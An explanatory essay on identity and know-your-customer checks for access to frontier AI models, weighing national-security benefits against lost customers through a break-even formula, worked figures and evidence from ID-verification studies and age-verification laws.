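# The trade-off between easy sign-up and national security controls on frontier AI models

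## What identity checks on AI models are and why they appeared

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models, usually called labs, mostly keep the model files on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so they can choose their customers. Some labs instead publish open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, so no provider controls access. An identity check requires a customer to show who they are, usually with a government ID and a live selfie. Few customers of AI companies faced one before 2025.

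In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to identify their customers, as banks do. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced an ID check for organizations that build software on its newest models. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, announced in April 2026 that it would ask some of its users for ID, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its two newest models.

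### How people reach a frontier model

The simplest route is a chat subscription, where a person makes an account on a website or app and types messages to the model. Developers use the API, the interface that lets software use a model. Each request includes a key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. A business that already rents computers from a cloud company can turn on a model in that account. Resellers also sell access to models, with or without the provider's permission.

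OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra through several of these routes in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations got it first, with ChatGPT subscribers and API developers due to follow within days. Amazon's cloud customers could soon use it through Bedrock, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The route matters for identity checks because it determines who deals with the customer. When a customer goes through a reseller, the lab sees the reseller's accounts and may know nothing about the person using them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes commercial proxy services that resell Claude to AI companies in China, where Anthropic itself offers no commercial access.

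Ordinary sign-up has required very little. The Miami Herald describes the process for chatbots: "You signed up, clicked past a few terms, and started typing." Developers have had to do slightly more. OpenAI asks many new developers for a phone number when they create their first API key. According to OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number*, the same number can be used for up to three accounts. This check shows that a developer controls a phone but provides almost no information about whose phone it is.

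This openness suits the product because one more trial user costs a lab little, and people can only find out whether a model is good at a particular job by trying it. A developer can compare several labs' models in an afternoon without talking to a salesperson, and someone who likes a chatbot's free version may later pay for it or introduce it at work.

### Proofing, authentication, KYC and business verification

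People use "verification" to mean several different things. One is identity proofing, which means establishing once that an account belongs to a particular real person. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, describes it as a process in which an applicant provides evidence of identity. For example, a customer might photograph a passport and then take a selfie.

Authentication means showing at each login that the person present is the one who holds the account. NIST (2025) treats it as a separate process from identity checks. For example, someone who logs in from a new laptop may be emailed a code. OpenAI's *Why Am I Being Asked to Verify My Login?* describes this as a way to ensure that only the owner can get into an account. Identity checks and authentication can fail independently. A thief with a stolen password gets past authentication even if the account's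 owner once showed a genuine passport, and someone who opened an account with a forged passport will pass every later login check.

Know-your-customer, or KYC, is the duty, taken from banking, to establish who a customer is and to watch for signs of risk. *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), from the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, FinCEN, divides the work into four elements: identifying the customer, identifying the people who own a customer that is a company, understanding what the relationship is for, and monitoring it. Identity proofing, such as checking a passport and a selfie, covers only the first element. A bank with a small furniture importer as a client would also learn what payments to expect, and it should notice if large transfers to an unrelated country began a year later.

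Business verification establishes that an organization exists, who runs it and, in stricter forms, who owns it. For example, a company applying to OpenAI may have to give its legal name, its registered address, a tax or registration number and proof that the applicant is authorized to act for it. Banks must also identify the people who own, control and profit from a company, as FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* explains. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists owners' names among the things a business should have ready, though either could look them up in a company register.

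Egan and Heim proposed extending KYC to compute providers, mostly cloud companies, which rent out the computing power that labs use to train models. US rules dating from October 2022 restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese firm could still rent the same chips remotely, and US cloud companies did not have to verify who was renting. Under the proposal, providers would scrutinize only customers above a threshold of total computing operations, which the government would revise as training methods improved. They would also keep records, look for fraud and report high-risk customers to the government. The proposal would not ban Chinese cloud customers. A cloud company can see how much computing power each customer uses and shut it off at any time, whereas an exported chip cannot be recalled. Microsoft had already suggested something similar.

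That scheme was aimed at people who build models, and Egan and Heim left large-scale use of finished models for other work. The labs' later checks apply to people who use finished models, a much larger group, most of whom do nothing that would interest a security agency.

### A check, step by step

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says the company may ask customers for business verification, identity verification or both before they can use certain products, features, models or programmes. Advertisers currently need only business verification. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company also occasionally asks ordinary users for a government ID and makes no exceptions. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company may ask for verification when users access certain capabilities, as part of routine "platform integrity checks", or for other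 safety and compliance measures.

It is unclear which users will face an identity check. Anthropic has not said what share of them will, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said in June 2026 that the requirement in the new privacy policy applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. The help page lists broader grounds, so the spokesperson may have meant only the appeals process that the new policy introduced. The policy covers the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business subscriptions, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*.

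The AI company then usually sends the customer to an outside firm to be verified. Anthropic uses Persona Identities, which specializes in identity checks, and OpenAI sent developers to the same firm when it launched its own check in 2025.

Both labs then require an original, physical, unexpired government-issued photo ID. Passports, driver's licences and national identity cards qualify, and OpenAI also lists residence permits and employment authorization cards. Both refuse scans, screenshots, photocopies, digital driver's licences, temporary paper IDs, student cards and bank cards. They probably insist on a physical card in front of a camera because a stored image is easy to edit and share.

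The customer may also have to take a live selfie. According to a description of Persona's method that a developer copied into *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Persona compares the information on the ID with official databases and with other information the user has supplied. It also checks the selfie for signs that a live person is in front of the camera, then matches the face against the ID photo. Persona, not Anthropic, stores the images, but Anthropic can open the records on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal. The process is quick for a customer who has the ID at hand, and one version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* put the typical time at under five minutes.

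The two companies handle failed checks differently. At both, a check can fail because of a blurry photo, an expired ID card or a technical fault. Anthropic allows several tries and then offers a contact form. OpenAI states that nobody can manually override a result and that it will give no further details about a decision. Customers can retry or appeal only if the notice offers that option, but they keep the access they had before. In the weeks after the 2025 launch, developers in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* complained of getting stuck. One had submitted a photo of his licence that was blurry and afterwards found only expired links. Another wrote to Persona, whose support staff referred him back to the company that had sent him. These complaints show how the process can fail but not how often, because people who post in a complaint thread are not representative of all applicants.

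Passing an identity check does not guarantee full access. OpenAI may require a separate review for some models and programmes, including the trusted access programmes that give vetted users abilities withheld from ordinary accounts. An individual can verify only one account or organization. Anthropic may ban an account even after a successful check. Its listed reasons include creating the account from an unsupported location.

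### What the checks are meant to prevent

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that a "small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies, and that it was adding verification to reduce unsafe use while still offering advanced models to everyone else. For its article *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts*, IT Brew asked OpenAI which threats it had in mind and got no reply. The article cited a January 2025 Bloomberg report that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed to be connected with the Chinese lab DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

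OpenAI's restrictions fit that background. According to *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, unverified developers on its lower usage tiers could not use the new o3 and o4-mini models, while those on the higher tiers could use them but could not see the running summary of the model's reasoning. These summaries help anyone training a rival model but are of little use to, say, a writer of phishing emails, which suggests that OpenAI may have withheld them to hinder rivals. OpenAI did not give this as a reason.

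Despite its name, the organization check of 2025 was a form of identity proofing in which one person showed an ID and the organization's account then counted as verified. Business Standard (2025) reported that OpenAI accepted IDs from more than 200 countries but did not consider every organization eligible. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that the check did not cover individual users.

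The labs and their supporters in government cite three security aims for checking customers. The first is to stop dangerous use, especially cyberattacks and the making of biological weapons. Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that future models might carry out sophisticated automated attacks and help non-experts design such weapons.

The second purpose is to stop adversarial distillation, the unauthorized, large-scale use of a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic treats this as a security problem as well as a commercial one, because the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and copying lets foreign labs catch up despite export controls.

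The third is to keep out barred countries and firms. Anthropic refuses to serve any business more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places such as China, wherever that business operates (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025).

### Age checks

Some services use the same cameras and documents for a different purpose, to keep children out. Anthropic requires Claude users to be adults. When it suspects that a user is a minor, it disables the account and offers an age check run by Yoti, another outside firm. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the user can take a selfie, from which Yoti's software estimates an age, and Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. A person can therefore pass without anyone learning their name, so this check would be useless against a distiller.

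OpenAI gives teenagers a more restricted version of ChatGPT and guesses which users are teenagers from signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day when they log in. Adults mistaken for teenagers can correct the error through Persona. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* lists Italy as one of the places where the law requires an age check.

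People understandably confuse identity checks with age checks. Anthropic's June 2026 privacy policy refers to verifying "your age or identity", and Gizmodo called the checks an age-verification requirement.

### Company rules and government controls

Anthropic chose to put its ownership rule in its terms of service and could drop it at any time. It explained the rule by saying that firms under Chinese control can face legal duties to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. A customer who breaks the rule risks losing their account. An export control, by contrast, is a legal restriction on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. Every supplier within its scope must comply or risk legal penalties.

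In June 2026, Anthropic published its new privacy policy shortly before the government's order on foreign nationals, and some users concluded that the ID checks were meant to enforce the order. Techzine suggested that Anthropic might be hoping to use the checks to get its blocked models back. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, denied any connection, and the timing supports him, since the company had announced its work with Persona two months earlier. Gizmodo also pointed out that in most US states a driver's licence does not show citizenship, and that foreigners living in the country on a visa can get one. Anthropic would have needed different documents to establish whether the order allowed it to serve someone.

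## The argument that security is bought with slower growth

An identity check adds to what product designers call onboarding friction, meaning the time, effort, delay and disclosure that a new customer must accept before using a product. Some people will not accept it. If the check also keeps out hackers or foreign labs, the company has gained some security but lost some customers.

Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said that AI companies face a trade-off between stopping misuse and keeping their products easy to access. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She expected many countermeasures to obstruct normal commercial use by mistakenly flagging legitimate activity. She focused on the misuse of models, especially copying by Chinese firms, and did not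 discuss ID checks, but the trade-off applies to them too.

Set out in full, the argument for accepting slower growth has four premises:

1. Checks turn away some legitimate customers.
2. Losing those customers harms the lab, and it may harm national security too if rivals gain.
3. Checks stop or slow some adversaries.
4. The harm averted outweighs the loss.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company "chose to forgo several hundred million dollars in revenue" to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and he described this as acting against its short-term interest. When the ban on Chinese-owned firms began, a company executive had put the cost in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

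Amodei had a reason to stress the lost revenue, because the US defence department was then threatening to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The revenue was also from firms that Anthropic refused because of their ownership or links, so Anthropic would have lost it even if its checks had been instant. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many ordinary customers give up when a lab asks for a passport.

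### What each premise needs

Checks lose legitimate customers through abandonment, when applicants give up, and false rejection, when the check refuses legitimate applicants who tried to pass. The premise holds only if these people wanted the product for lawful purposes and left because of the check. A developer who signs up out of curiosity, sees a request for ID and closes the tab might never have paid for anything. A lab can test this by showing the check to a random half of its applicants and comparing the two halves some months later. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) recommends partial rollouts of this general kind.

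The same paper describes a design that need not turn anyone away, in which the lab asks for verification only when the model would otherwise have refused the request. A biologist asking about a dangerous pathogen can accept the refusal, as before, or show ID and get an answer, so nobody is worse off. If a lab instead adds a check to something it used to provide without one, legitimate users have to do extra work even if the system works perfectly. Whether the first premise is true therefore depends partly on what customers could do before the check was added, and on what a rival lets them do without one.

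How much a lost customer matters may depend on when the lab loses them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that labs recoup a significant fraction of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after its broad release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. He added that companies are building data centres for a worldwide market, and that nobody is spending $100 billion on one to serve a hundred approved customers. Ball was about to join OpenAI, as Axios had reported earlier that month in *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), but he presented the essay as his own view.

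Ball was writing about a government that delays releases, which stops every customer for a while. A check at sign-up stops some customers permanently, but the two losses are comparable. If a model earned its revenue evenly over twenty weeks (an invented figure), a one-week delay would cost the lab 5% of the total, as would a check that turned away 5% of revenue from the first day onward. Ball does not say how long the window lasts or what fraction of the cost a lab recovers in it, so it is hard to tell how much more a check costs once his point is taken into account.

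The national-security argument holds only if customers leave for a foreign rival and the rival gains something useful from the move, such as revenue or a larger community of developers. Displacement, meaning a customer's move to a rival or an open-weight model that requires no check, does not harm national security in this way if the customer goes from one American lab to another. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, made the argument in mid-2026, after the government had restricted new models from two American labs. He wrote that America had set out to win the AI race by being pro-innovation and warned, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, which quoted the remark, also reported a surge in the use of Chinese open models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models. But customers were trying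 to cut their AI bills at the time, so the surge is weak evidence that restrictions drove them away.

Toner told the senators that a policy aimed only at copying could do more harm than good if it restricted how US companies offer their products. It could also draw resources away from more important work, such as detecting Chinese use of AI for cyberattacks. In that case, the policy would reduce security as well as growth.

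A check stops or slows an adversary only if it refuses them or makes access harder, and only if they can't get an equally good model elsewhere. An attacker who fails one lab's check but gets the same help from another is delayed only briefly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, treats vetting users as a way to limit how many potential attackers can reach a powerful model. It also warns AI companies to expect users to adapt, as some bank customers did. When banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, those customers split their transactions across several days or accounts.

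An adversary has the fewest alternatives while a model is well ahead of its rivals. If Ball is right, the lab also earns its best margins during that period. A check therefore tends to be most useful when it costs the lab the most. If the lab waits until the check costs less, the adversary may no longer need its model.

The last premise requires comparing lost sales with harms that may include deaths, and it also depends on how long the security lasts. *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that China will reach advanced AI eventually, probably within a handful of years. If so, refusing a Chinese lab only delays China's progress, and the comparison should count only the value of that delay. The delay could still be very valuable, for example if defenders use the time to repair vulnerable software. This argument applies less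 to a criminal who wants to attack a hospital this month, because stopping that attack prevents all of its harm.

### A break-even rule

The premises fit into a simple rule for a single applicant. A check is worth making when

q·r·H > (1 − q)·a·V + c

where

- q is the share of applicants who are adversaries
- r is the share of their harm that the check prevents
- H is the harm an average adversary would do without the check
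- a is abandonment, the share of legitimate applicants who give up at the check
- V is the value of a legitimate customer
- c is the cost of running one check

The left side is the harm the check is expected to avert per applicant. The right side is the expected loss, which is the chance that the applicant is legitimate, times the chance that they leave, times what they were worth, plus the fee for the check. A fuller version would add false rejections to a.

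The figures in this example are invented. One applicant in 10,000 is an adversary, the check prevents half of the harm adversaries would do, 10% of legitimate applicants give up, a customer is worth $300 and a check costs $2. Among a million applicants, 100 are adversaries and about 100,000 legitimate customers leave. The lab loses about $30 million from those departures and spends $2 million on checks. In return, it prevents as much harm as it would by stopping 50 adversaries completely. The check is worth making if H, the harm an average adversary would do, is more than $32 million divided by 50, or about $640,000.

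The next table changes one input at a time.

| Changed input (all others as in the example) | Break-even harm per adversary |
|---|---|
| No change | $640,000 |
| Adversaries are 1 in 1,000 | $64,000 |
| Adversaries are 1 in 100,000 | $6.4 million |
| Check prevents all of the harm | $320,000 |
| Check prevents 5% of the harm | $6.4 million |
| 1% of customers give up | $100,000 |
| 20% of customers give up | $1.2 million |
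| A customer is worth $3,000 | $6.0 million |
| A check costs $20 | $1.0 million |

Doubling q or r halves the break-even figure, and doubling a or V nearly doubles it. Doubling the $2 fee that a lab pays its verification company raises the figure by only about 6%, so the fee matters little unless the check needs something expensive, such as a human reviewer.

Some of these quantities are much more uncertain than others. A lab knows roughly what its customers are worth and can measure how many abandon sign-up. But it can only count the adversaries it catches, so q may be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. H is even more uncertain, because it covers both a spammer who does a few hundred dollars of damage and a terrorist who might do billions. So two sensible people could agree on the abandonment rate and still disagree about whether to check anyone.

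A rare catastrophe can determine the result of this calculation by itself. If one adversary in 10,000 would cause $10 billion of harm, that person alone raises the average harm per adversary to $1 million, well above the break-even point. But this only supports the check if it works against such a person, and the most dangerous adversaries are probably the best at getting past it.

This can make it misleading to multiply averages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 99% of adversaries are petty offenders who each do $1,000 of harm, and that the check prevents 90% of it. The other 1% are professionals who each do $60 million of harm, and the check prevents only 5% of that. The average adversary then does about $601,000 of harm, and the average r is 0.89. Multiplying these averages gives $536,000 of harm averted per adversary, which is more than the $320,000 it costs to check the 10,000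 applicants among whom there is one adversary. The check actually averts about $31,000 per adversary. A careful version of the rule calculates q·r·H separately for each type of adversary and adds the results.

A lab can also make each check more likely to reach an adversary by checking only the riskiest accounts. If the riskiest 1% of accounts contain half of all adversaries, one in 200 of those accounts belongs to an adversary, and the break-even harm falls to about $13,000. But the other half of the adversaries are never checked. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* describes this sort of tuning, in which a provider adjusts the strictness of verification and the thresholds of the software that flags risky requests. According to the paper, the best setting depends on technical limits, liability, regulatory pressure and business priorities. The last three concern the provider's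 own position, so the best setting for the provider may not be the best for everyone else.

### Who bears the harm

When a lab loses a customer, the lab bears the $300 loss, but if a criminal uses its model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the harm. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and they expect a company to give it too little weight.

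Suppose the lab bears 1% of the harm its users do, through lawsuits and lost business, and the average adversary does $5 million of harm. In the example above, the check averts $250 of harm per applicant and costs about $32, so it is worthwhile for society. But the lab's share of the benefit is only $2.50 per applicant, so the check would lose it money unless the average adversary did at least $64 million of harm.

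In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, Hashim calls the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a case of "a private company grading its own homework". He thinks that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer should have the final say on whether its model is safe to release. He is writing about releasing models, but developers have the same incentive when they decide which customers to admit. He objects that outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 is safe, though he does not claim that it is dangerous.

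Outsiders can also lose when a lab turns customers away. Ball argues that an economy benefits from a general-purpose technology only when it spreads widely, because people discover what it is for by using it, and that the defensive benefits of AI need wide distribution too. For instance, a two-person security firm that gives up at an ID check might have found a flaw in software that thousands of companies use. If such benefits are common, a customer is worth more to society than to the lab. In the table, raising V to $3,000 increased the break-even harm to $6 million, above the $5 million assumed in this example. A lab that ignored outsiders could therefore impose too many checks as well as too few. The externality argument supports stricter checks only if the harm outsiders suffer from misuse exceeds the benefit they would have gained from the lost customers.

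Competition between labs complicates the calculation further. When a customer leaves one lab for another, the first lab loses $300, but the only loss to society is the inconvenience of switching and any difference in quality. Similarly, when an adversary moves to another lab, the first lab counts that as a success even though the public is no safer.

One possible example is a Beijing founder interviewed by The Information, who lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, shortly after the company announced its ID policy. Over the following weekend he switched to OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI also bars customers in China, but it did not ask for ID. This is a single case, and the founder did not know whether the new policy had caused the shutdown. If it did, Anthropic lost a user without helping to keep American models out of China.

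### Whether one lab can act alone

The founder's switch points to an argument for a common rule. If only one lab asks for ID, customers who dislike the check can use a competitor. *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, by analysts at the market research firm Forrester, predicts that some users may do this or run open-weight models themselves. Each lab might prefer that all labs check ID, yet hesitate to go first.

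A rule that covered every American lab would lower the break-even harm. Suppose 80% of the customers who leave in the worked example go to another American lab that does not check. If all the labs checked, those customers would have no reason to move, so abandonment would fall from 10% to 2% and the break-even harm from $640,000 to about $160,000. The check would probably prevent more harm too, since an adversary could no longer switch to an American lab that does not check. Banks already work this way. A customer who objects to showing a passport at one American bank gains nothing by going to another. Egan and Heim wanted the government to ensure the same for companies that rent out computing power. Access to models had no equivalent rule when *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, described the standards as fragmented and decided ad hoc by each lab.

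Whether labs need an enforced rule depends on what each would do if the others checked their customers. If every lab would check too, they only need some assurance that the others will keep their word. If each would rather drop its own checks and take the customers its rivals turn away, someone has to enforce the rule.

Opponents of a common rule can reply that a lab has its own reasons to check users, including its reputation. A hospital choosing an AI supplier may prefer a lab that seems careful, and a lab whose model helped with a notorious attack could lose far more customers than it would have lost by checking. Ball expects similar market pressure on labs that fail independent safety audits. He thinks few large companies would buy from an uncertified lab and that such a lab would struggle to find insurance. This seems plausible for audits, which business customers can ask to see, but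 it is less clear that a hospital would care whether a lab checks new users' passports. Competitors may also follow a lab that tightens access first instead of taking its customers. Forrester thought Anthropic's move might prompt Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to restrict their own services further.

Liability might also give labs a reason to check their customers. If courts made labs pay for the harm done by their users, labs would have to take that harm into account, and the externality would shrink. How much it shrank would depend on the law. An earlier proposal by Ball would give developers a safe harbour, meaning protection from certain lawsuits. *Liability for Misuse of Models* explains that developers could still face claims when a model escapes their control or when the harm comes from their own use of it. Protection from claims over users' misuse would weaken the incentive to check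 customers, unless a lab had to run checks to earn it. Ball's June 2026 essay sets roughly that kind of condition by offering a safe harbour to labs that pass an audit. Liability is also limited because a lab cannot pay out more than it and its insurers have, and because a victim would need to show that the model contributed to the attack.

A lab's strongest private motive for checking customers is to stop competitors from copying its models. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the American security think tank CNAS, helping a competitor costs a lab more than it earns from the competitor's use of its API. The lab itself therefore bears much of H, so it would want to check suspicious accounts whatever its rivals did. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information to detect such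 copying through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. This makes it hard to believe that labs can never cooperate on security without a law. OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 also introduced checks on their own initiative, although both could limit the damage by applying them to only some customers.

A lab's interest in preventing copying gives it no reason to look for someone planning a cyberattack on a power company. Even that interest is limited, because the lab does not bear all the harm when its model is copied. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, other Chinese developers can learn from the result. They may then compete with every American lab.

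Other companies in the chain have less at stake. Cloud providers offer many labs' models and do not depend on any one lab staying ahead. Routing services like OpenRouter earn money by processing as many requests as possible, and they can hide the end customer from the lab. Unauthorized resellers make their money by hiding the customer. CNAS concludes that no single actor has enough visibility, authority or incentive to deal with copying alone. If only the labs ran checks, determined adversaries would turn to these intermediaries, so a common rule would have to cover the intermediaries too.

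The labs could try to agree privately on a customer check, but American competition law makes this risky. An article in ProMarket argues that Project Glasswing, an alliance in which large companies share sensitive information and best practices, could violate section 1 of the Sherman Antitrust Act. That law can prohibit competitors from sharing information or jointly refusing to deal with someone. An agreement among labs to turn away the same customers would invite a similar complaint. Toner testified that companies' lawyers were already advising them to limit their coordination against copying, and she asked the Justice Department to clarify what it would allow. CNAS wants similar guidance, along with an industry forum where companies could compare coded signals of suspicious activity without revealing customers' prompts. These proposals would make it easier for labs to act on a shared interest,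 but they would not oblige any lab to check its customers. Where the labs have little interest in checking, as with harm to outsiders, only the government could require it.

By July 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a case for regulating frontier models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Each company may be willing to accept a burden that its rivals also have to carry. The companies may also see an advantage in regulation, because large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than start-ups can. An American rule would not reach open-weight models that people have already downloaded, or labs in countries that don't copy the rule. The amount of harm it prevented would therefore depend on how far the models that required a check were ahead of those anyone could get without one.

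## How many customers identity checks turn away

The worked example assumed that 10% of legitimate applicants give up at a check. That figure was invented, and real figures are hard to find. Forrester expects Anthropic's check to drive away some users who find the process frustrating or object to showing ID for something as simple as a search, but it does not estimate how many. OpenAI's staff have told developers why some checks fail, but not how often. The best measurements come from American pornography laws, a government test of ID software and Korean discussion forums.

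### Four kinds of friction

| Kind of friction | What happens to a legitimate customer | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Abandonment | Sees the check and gives up | Show the check to a random half of applicants and subtract the share of the other half who would have left anyway |
| False rejection | Tries to pass and is refused | Put people known to be genuine through the check and count the refusals |
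| Delay | Gets access, but late | Record the time from request to first use, including for people still waiting |
| Displacement | Uses a rival or an open-weight model instead | Follow the same people across several providers |

Displacement overlaps with the other three because it describes where customers go rather than why they left. For example, someone whom a check refuses may then sign up with a competitor.

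The simplest statistic is the completion rate, the share of people shown a check who pass it. Suppose 1,000 people see a check and 700 pass. The other 300 might include curious visitors who would never have paid, genuine customers with blurry photos, employees waiting for a manager to find the right document, and people working for a foreign lab, whom the check is meant to stop. The lab running the check would respond differently to each group, and it can't tell from its own records how many of the 300 went to a competitor.

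The completion rate also depends on who is counted. If only 800 of the 1,000 people start photographing a document and 700 finish the check, the rate is either 70% of all 1,000 people or 87.5% of those who started. Companies that sell identity checks have an incentive to advertise the higher figure.

### Failed checks at OpenAI

Developers on OpenAI's forum have reported many false rejections, some at organizations in the company's top usage tier. In the thread *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, one developer reported getting the same error on about ten attempts. Another had a phone with a broken main camera, found no option to use a webcam, and ran out of time. A third said they no longer matched the photo on their valid ID because they had aged twelve years, and complained of hearing nothing for weeks after sending in incorporation papers. OpenAI's staff later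 replied that this developer's organization had been approved.

Staff explained that several different problems could look like a failed ID check. The message "unable to verify" could appear because an account had tripped an "integrity flag", even if the ID was valid. Other attempts failed because the same ID had been used to verify a different organization within the past 90 days, or because a software fault had left a recently upgraded account stuck. At first, customers could not restart the process themselves.

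The integrity flags are the hardest to interpret, because an outsider reading a complaint can't tell whether OpenAI wrongly rejected an honest business or correctly caught an unauthorized reseller. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a customer wrote in August 2025 that Persona had confirmed his ID but that OpenAI still refused him access, gave no reason and did not let him retry. He said he was having to switch to competitors to keep his projects going.

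Like the complaints after the 2025 launch, these threads show that identity checks sometimes reject legitimate customers, but not how often. They also suggest that these rejections can lead customers to go elsewhere.

### How often software refuses genuine people

A study with the US General Services Administration (GSA) measured how often identity checks refuse genuine people. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested products from five companies on 3,991 people. Participants used their own phones to photograph an ID and take a selfie for each product, in random order. The researchers reviewed the attempts by hand to exclude fraud, then counted each product's refusals for any reason, whether a poor photo, an unreadable document or a failed face match.

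| Product (code name) | Genuine people refused | Margin for group differences | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 points | None reported |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 points | None reported |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 points | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, refused less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 points | Black participants and those with the darkest skin, refused more often |
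| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 points | None reported |

The margins separate real differences between groups from chance. The researchers redrew their sample 1,000 times, recorded how far the most extreme group's rate deviated each time, and treated a group as unequal only if its rate fell outside the resulting range. Three other products came close to the limit for people with the darkest skin. That group had only 576 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

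Even the best product refused about one genuine person in ten. If 10% of legitimate applicants gave up and a check then refused 10.5% of the rest, a lab would lose 19.5% of them. That would nearly double the break-even harm in the worked example.

The real loss could be smaller, because the participants never learned whether they had passed. A customer who wants access would take a sharper photo and try again. If failures were random, a second attempt would cut refusals from 10.5% to about 1%. But an old ID photo or a bad phone camera will spoil the second attempt too. GSA planned to examine which step caused the most false rejections and whether people with newer or more expensive phones had fewer. The results would help show how many more customers would pass if a lab allowed retries, as Anthropic does.

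The study's rates are probably also too low because they cover only people who finished all five checks. They don't count abandonment, and they exclude the people who dropped out partway, who Fatima and colleagues suspected were less comfortable with the technology.

It is unclear how well the figures apply to Persona, the firm that OpenAI and Anthropic have used, because the study kept its vendors anonymous. An earlier privacy assessment for the project listed six companies but not Persona, according to Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024). The results also don't cover how many forgeries each product caught, so Hedgehog may have been bad software or may have been strict with everyone.

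### Where people go instead

Since 2023, 25 American states have passed laws requiring pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. These laws provide unusually good evidence about whether checks push users to sites without them, because the largest sites responded differently. Pornhub complied, while XVideos, whose owner is based in the Czech Republic, continued without checks.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google search data to measure the effect of age-verification laws. Because searches also change for other reasons, they used data from states without such a law to estimate how searches in the states with one would have developed without it, a method called synthetic control. They fitted the model to the period before each law and treated the later difference between predicted and actual searches as the law's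 effect.

Over the three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than predicted, while searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher and searches for VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, were 23.6% higher. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and reran the analysis in hundreds of ways for each search term. The direction of the effect held at least 98% of the time for the two websites and 81% of the time for VPNs. The published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), has the same three figures.

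XVideos gained roughly a third as many searches as Pornhub lost. The percentage changes were similar in size, but Pornhub started with about three times as many searches. For every 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos without a law, there would be about 147 for Pornhub and 148 for XVideos with one.

Most of this evidence concerns blocks, however, because Pornhub ran an age check only in Louisiana and withdrew from nearly all the other states. In Louisiana, searches for Pornhub fell by about 35 points on Google's scale, where 100 is the busiest week, compared with 34 points across all the states studied. The scale is relative, so the comparison is rough, but the check seems to have reduced searches about as much as a complete block, even though visitors could use a state-approved digital wallet that revealed only that they were over 18.

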